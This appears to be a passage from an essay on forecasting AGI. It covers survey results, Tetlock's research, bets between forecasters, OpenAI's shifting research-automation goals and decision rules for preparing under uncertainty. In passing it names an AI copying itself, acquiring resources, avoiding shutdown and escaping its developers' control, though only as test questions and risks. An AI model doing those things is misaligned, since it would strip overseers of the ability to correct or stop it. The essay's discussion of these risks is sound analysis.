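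The forum essay on AGI by 2032 is more extreme. It puts the chance well below 0.1%, with more than 95% confidence. Those two figures are hard to defend together. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, at least ten times the stated figure.

The essay also shows how a sceptic can use evidence unevenly. It cited failed predictions by Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton as a reason to doubt forecasts of AGI, but did not give comparable attention to failed predictions by sceptics. It did propose a fair test, which was whether language models could produce a new scientific idea, and said they had not produced one despite writing trillions of words. One reader replied that they would soon prove new mathematics by combining existing results, and within a year they had. A sceptic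 can still say that mathematics is a special case, but the author proposed the test and ought to raise the estimate.

Officials had different incentives. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models were similar in ability and none was pulling ahead. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproved.

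GPT-5's disappointing launch couldn't disprove that AGI was near. Someone who gave AGI by 2028 a 20% chance, and thought such a launch twice as likely if AGI was further off, should have lowered their estimate to about 11%. GPT-5's time horizon was also in line with METR's trend, and progress has since sped up. The two advisers who dismissed imminent AGI served an administration that wanted few restrictions on American AI companies, and imminent AGI would have been an argument for more. This doesn't show that they were insincere. But the AI Now Institute describes the US government as the chief enabler of a race to AGI, so the critics' account is harder to sustain when two officials friendly to the industry dismiss the idea. Wanting to help AI companies evidently doesn't determine what someone says about AGI.

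### What 4,260 researchers said

O'Donovan and colleagues suspected that a few powerful voices were giving the public a distorted picture of what AI researchers think. In June and July 2024 they invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, and many respondents may have read "inevitable" as "very likely".

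When researchers were asked what one thing worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term dangers. But even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 11%, and another 4% named alignment and control. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and still worry more about misinformation. The 3% includes only researchers whose top worry was existential risk, so it doesn't measure how many take the risk seriously.

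| Main worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. That fits O'Sullivan's view that believing in inevitability encourages faster development, although people who like AI may find it easier to believe that AGI is coming. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more worried about existential risk, so the belief isn't confined to one political camp.

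Employment had smaller effects. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%), the opposite of what we would expect if people simply believed what served their financial interests. These results call for caution because only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

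### Does interest or affiliation predict error?

The forecasting record can partly answer this question because forecasts, unlike the worries recorded in attitude surveys, can be scored against events. Company leaders, who had the largest stake in AI, expected too much progress. Superforecasters, who had little stake, expected too little, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated progress by more than the specialists did. Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, also made forecasts that were too low, though less so than most. If that affiliation reliably led people to exaggerate AI's progress, his forecasts should have been too high. However, he is one person, and the tournament had only four resolved questions about AI progress. Financial interest seems to predict the direction of some errors, but people without it have also made large ones.

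The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the question on a larger scale in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Their accuracy depended little on whether they were on the left or the right, and more on how they thought. Borrowing an old distinction, Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they confidently explained events with a single theory, and foxes if they drew on several theories and changed their minds more easily. The foxes gave more accurate probabilities. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit their theory.

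Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea, is a reason for caution about Kurzweil's law of acceleration and Marcus's theory of what neural networks lack. But the finding is an average, and a hedgehog does very well when the big idea is true. Superforecasters, who tend to be foxes, underestimated AI. Tetlock's questions concerned politics and economics, where one force rarely dominates for long, whereas AI has improved steadily with computing power for more than a decade. A reader can reasonably trust a hedgehog more on next year's AI test scores than on society in 2050.

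Tetlock later helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute, which examined the division over AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In the study, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't spent weeks reading, debating and explaining each other's views. The worried participants were specialists, recruited largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant still put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

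The debate hardly brought the sceptics and the worried participants closer, which suggests that they didn't disagree merely because the sceptics were unfamiliar with the arguments or the worried participants had never met a good objection. Because of how the Institute recruited the participants, group membership could explain some of the difference, but so could the kinds of evidence that specialists and generalists trust. The sceptics expected change to be slow and wanted strong evidence for an extraordinary claim, while the worried group thought that powerful AI would be dangerous by default.

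The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Much of the dispute was about how soon AI would cause harm, and the groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery.

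## What should follow from admitting that a forecast may fail?

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had to look for questions whose answers would change their minds, but nobody asks this of most public forecasters. Many of them admit they could be wrong, but the admission is empty unless they also say what would show they were wrong, and by when. Saying how the forecast might be wrong also helps, because a confident prediction about AI can fail in at least five ways.

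| What happens | What has failed | What may still be right |
|---|---|---|
| The technology never arrives | The claim that someone will build it | The claim that it is possible |
| It arrives late | The date | The expected effects |
| It arrives but society changes little | The claim about its effects | The forecast of what AI can do |
| People stop it | Any claim that it was inevitable | A forecast that assumed nobody would |
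| A leading company fails | The claim about that company | Everything claimed about the technology |

A forecast that a technology will arrive can be proved wrong only if it gives a date, because nobody can observe that the technology will never arrive. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI solved one in September 2026. An error of nine months matters a lot to someone who bet money on the date, but very little to a university planning the future of its mathematics department.

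AI could also arrive without quickly transforming anything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but spread slowly. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI doesn't count against this view, because it doesn't show how long a hospital will take to change its procedures.

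A ban on AI development would leave some forecasts untested. The *AI 2027* group's November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a ban in 2027 wouldn't refute them. Forecasters who add such a condition only after a ban deserve less credit.

The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step. He was wrong about his company, but within a year other developers' systems had solved famous open problems. Failure can also be financial. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* is between two people who both expect slower progress than *AI 2027* predicts. One thinks a crash is about 25% likely, and the other about 4%. One of their criteria for a crash is Nvidia's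 data centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Such a fall would ruin some investors, but it would not make any existing model less capable.

### What would show it, and by when

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Einstein's theory of gravity specified how far the sun should bend starlight, so astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have proved him wrong. Popper complained that followers of Freud, by contrast, could explain any behaviour.

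A 90% forecast isn't refuted when the event fails to happen, since that should occur one time in ten. But a forecaster can say in advance how much a result would change their estimate. Suppose someone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within seven years, spread evenly at 10 percentage points a year, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. If three years pass without it, 40 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall within the original deadline, so the probability of meeting that deadline should drop to about 57%. After six years without it, the probability should be 25%. Anyone who still says 70% must have found new evidence, which they ought to be able to name, or have moved the deadline without saying so.

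Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, thought scientists were right to protect a good theory from its first failures, as long as doing so led to new discoveries. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if the repairs only explain failures away.

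The same standard applies to AI. A sceptic surprised by AI's proofs can reasonably call mathematics a special case, because that explanation predicts that progress will remain slow wherever computers can't quickly check the work. An enthusiast who explains a missed date by saying that AI needs one more breakthrough should likewise say what the breakthrough would make possible.

Some dated predictions can't show which camp is right, because both camps make them. According to Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, both think AI will probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but, unless strong AGI is developed, will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

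### Premortems and bets

People who are convinced of a forecast find it hard to think of what could make it fail. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and each write down why. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues suggests why this helps. People gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when it was only possible. More reasons aren't necessarily better ones, so forecasters still have to estimate how likely each one is. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might imagine reaching New Year's Day 2031 without it and explain why, while a sceptic might explain how it had arrived by then. The most useful explanations would leave early signs. For example, if a shortage of electricity had held AGI back, data centres would have been opening late for years.

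A forecaster can also set low-end conditions, which would suggest too much optimism if AI missed them, and high-end conditions, which would suggest too little if AI met them. In *Hurtling through 2026*, the low-end conditions include solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad. One high-end condition is making a text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as a game the forecaster admires. Two AI models that helped with a check during the year agreed that this was clearly still out of reach. The game condition is a weak test because the result depends on the forecaster's own taste.

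Bets force people to agree on terms. Barnett and Besiroglu, who argued with a colleague in 2025 that AI's future is already written, offered a bet in 2022. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* challenged a claim that dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. It offered even odds, and two people accepted. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of several milestones occurred by the end of 2025. The milestones included a score above 90% on the MATH test, an olympiad gold medal, a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both at least two years before the deadline.

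The losing bettors conceded in an exemplary way, but the bet settled only part of the dispute. Two milestones were enough to decide it, so they could lose on AI's test results alone, even if AI still couldn't do the dishes. The result was good evidence that they had underestimated AI progress, but weak evidence that dangerous AI was close.

When a forecast is tested by a bet, the odds matter as much as the result. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, on ten tasks based on Marcus's criteria for AGI and human-level intelligence. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Counting only the money, Brundage breaks even if the probability of success is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Anyone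 who thinks success is less likely than that, including someone who puts it at 80%, could sensibly take Marcus's side. A win for Marcus would therefore count heavily against Brundage's confidence but do little to support a general scepticism about AI.

Bets on extinction work badly because nobody could collect afterward, so the sceptic usually pays first. A pessimist who takes $100 now and owes $200 in ten years if the world survives is in effect borrowing at about 7% a year. An ordinary loan at 5% would be a better deal, since extinction would cancel that debt too. Accepting the bet therefore shows that the pessimist is sincere or wants publicity, but reveals little about how likely they think extinction is.

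Most forecasters never bet, but they can publish corrections, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for *AI 2027* and Todd did for his own forecasts. Readers can learn from a correction only if they can still see the original wording next to it.

### OpenAI's goal for March 2028

On a livestream in October 2025, someone asked Sam Altman when AGI would happen. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he called the term overloaded and said OpenAI would instead aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" first, by September 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that he added, "We may totally fail at this goal," and promised to share setbacks.

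Jakub Pachocki described a system that would take on larger projects, from forming hypotheses to writing up results, with limited human supervision. This description is specific enough that the forecast could be shown to be wrong. Altman gave no probability. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling both goals "plausible", which could mean 20% or 70%. The wording has also changed since.

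| Date | What OpenAI's leaders or the company expected by March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" |
| June 2026 | Possibly "a significant fraction" of research done by AI "in tandem with our own researchers" |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision, with "strong progress" so far |

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave the June version without mentioning the earlier one. They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats this as a retreat from full autonomy and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. Almost any outcome could satisfy the June version, because OpenAI's researchers already use AI all day and nobody has said how large a significant fraction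 is.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, though Fortune (2026) noted that the company had used its own metrics. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The year before, Pachocki had said an intern should also reliably propose follow-on experiments. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the announcement, since human interns need help too, but outsiders had no agreed test for checking it.

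OpenAI could still write a test for its 2028 goal. Outside researchers might choose 20 open questions, and the system would take each from hypothesis to finished paper without help. Reviewers would then compare the papers with work by OpenAI's staff, without knowing which was which. If fewer than half met the staff's usual standard on 31 March 2028, OpenAI would have missed its October goal. The reason would also matter, because OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. A deliberate delay would be poor evidence that the technology was out of reach.

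Altman was too cautious about another date. He expected OpenAI's systems to begin making "small new discoveries" by 2026 and thought "big ones" were possible by 2028, but AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026.

### Can forecasters doubt too much?

Enough hedging can make a forecast impossible to test, though more through vague words than through wide ranges. Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI ends a century from now, which few people alive today will see, but his numbers can still be compared with bolder forecasts. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If someone else gives it 60%, its arrival by then would favour their forecast by a factor of three, and its failure to arrive would favour Ord's by a factor of two (0.8 ÷ 0.4). Altman's "plausible" can't be compared in this way because it gives no probability.

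Builders have a better excuse for ignoring doubt, because confidence may help them succeed. The American philosopher William James imagined a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to make the leap if he believes he can. Similarly, founders who wrongly believe their start-up has a 90% chance of success might keep working because of that belief, and so raise its real chance from 5% to 10%.

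James's example works because the leap depends on the climber's nerve, but confidence can't make a bad training method work. False confidence also does harm when other people act on it, such as investors or the engineers who decide whether a safety test is worth the delay. Builders often don't need it, because a project with a 10% chance of returning thirty times its cost is worth trying for anyone who can bear the loss. OpenAI planned about $1.4 trillion of computing while its chief executive admitted that the research goal might fail altogether.

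### When to prepare

People can also act without being certain. Let *p* be the probability of a harmful event, *C* the cost of preparing for it and *L* the loss that preparation would avoid if it happened. Someone who prepares pays *C* in any case. Someone who doesn't prepare loses *pL* on average. Preparing is therefore the better choice when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If preparing costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, the threshold for preparing is 5%. A minister who gives the event a 10% chance and an adviser who gives it 80% should both want to prepare, so they can decide without first settling their disagreement about the probability. If preparing would avoid only half the loss, *L* falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 10%.

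At a probability of exactly 5%, preparation turns out to be unnecessary 19 times out of 20, and false alarms can do damage of their own. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic of swine flu that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Ord worries about a loss of trust. He expects people to dismiss warnings about AI once 2027 has passed, because many readers took the year in *AI 2027* for a firm prediction. If each false alarm costs an extra *F*, the condition becomes

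*p* > (*C* + *F*) ÷ (*L* + *F*)

With the same cost and loss as before, an *F* of 1 raises the threshold from 5% to 9.5%, and an *F* of 5 raises it to 24%. Cheap and quiet preparations, such as better security for AI models, therefore make sense at much lower probabilities than public emergency measures.

The rule breaks down for tiny probabilities of enormous losses. In Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger promises a philosopher an astronomical reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. However little the philosopher trusts him, a large enough promise seems to justify handing over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone could justify any measure against AI by imagining a large enough disaster. One defence is to ask whether the probability has any basis, since nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of an AI disaster from a one-in-a-trillion chance. Another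 is to ask whether the measure might itself cause a disaster, as global surveillance to enforce a ban might.

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are much larger than that. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%, and at that level the threshold would justify very expensive measures. The argument then depends on whether the estimate is credible and whether the measures would work. The formula also leaves out who pays, and a government that imposes the cost on people who reject the forecast owes them a justification beyond the calculation.

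### Three ways to plan under uncertainty

Officials often want to wait until the experts agree. Suppose they could learn in a year whether the event was coming, but preparing that late would still cost 1 and avoid only half of the loss of 20. Waiting would then cost 11 if the event came and nothing if it didn't, for an average of 11*p*. Preparing at once is better when *p* is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so the chance to learn more raises the threshold from 5% to 9%. But if the answer comes too late for any preparation to help, waiting has no advantage and the threshold returns to 5%. Ord thinks AI is like this, because people probably won't resolve the uncertainty until the events arrive, when only blunt responses remain.

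Sarma and colleagues make a similar case, noting that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans with triggers for officials to reconsider. The triggers include AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. They would base safety measures on what AI can do, and support for workers on what happens in the labour market.

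A trigger needs a careful definition. By OpenAI's count, its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort in August for every workday of human labour, about 76% of the total. Someone could claim that this had already passed the second trigger, although people still set the research priorities and judged the results. Companies also control the data, so governments that rely on such triggers need independent measurements.

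In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues for spreading effort across many possible dates. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan for that term alone would miss 65% of the probability.

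Ord would put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for it, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for late arrival. By 2035, different companies may lead, perhaps because a bubble has burst and destroyed some of today's, and slow projects such as founding a research field would have had time to produce results. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

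The 80% is somewhat too high, because a book that starts to matter in 2031 has little time to do good if transformative AI arrives in 2033. Readers convinced by METR's evidence of faster progress will also want to discount the book's value more. But even if transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the book would keep about half its value. Ord also points out that a person's best project is often several times as good as their second best.

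In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on what AI will do to society once it is capable enough. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They disagree both with executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to make technology fit them. They group some of the industry's fiercest critics with the executives because those critics rely mainly on slowing AI down.

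Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials take years. They go further than defenders of the status quo often do, asking how regulators could make trials faster and whether computer simulation could replace part of them. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on alignment alone. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

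Much of this programme would be worthwhile even if AGI came late or never, since faster trials would help patients. But it depends heavily on the bottlenecks. A large change in output or employment within a year or two, in industries whose rules and organisation had hardly changed, would suggest that Kapoor and colleagues had overestimated them. Institutional reform is also slow. A new system for testing drugs might take a decade to build, which would be soon enough if AGI came late but no use against an AI that escaped its developers' control in 2027. To protect against that, companies would have to install security and monitoring before they train the system.
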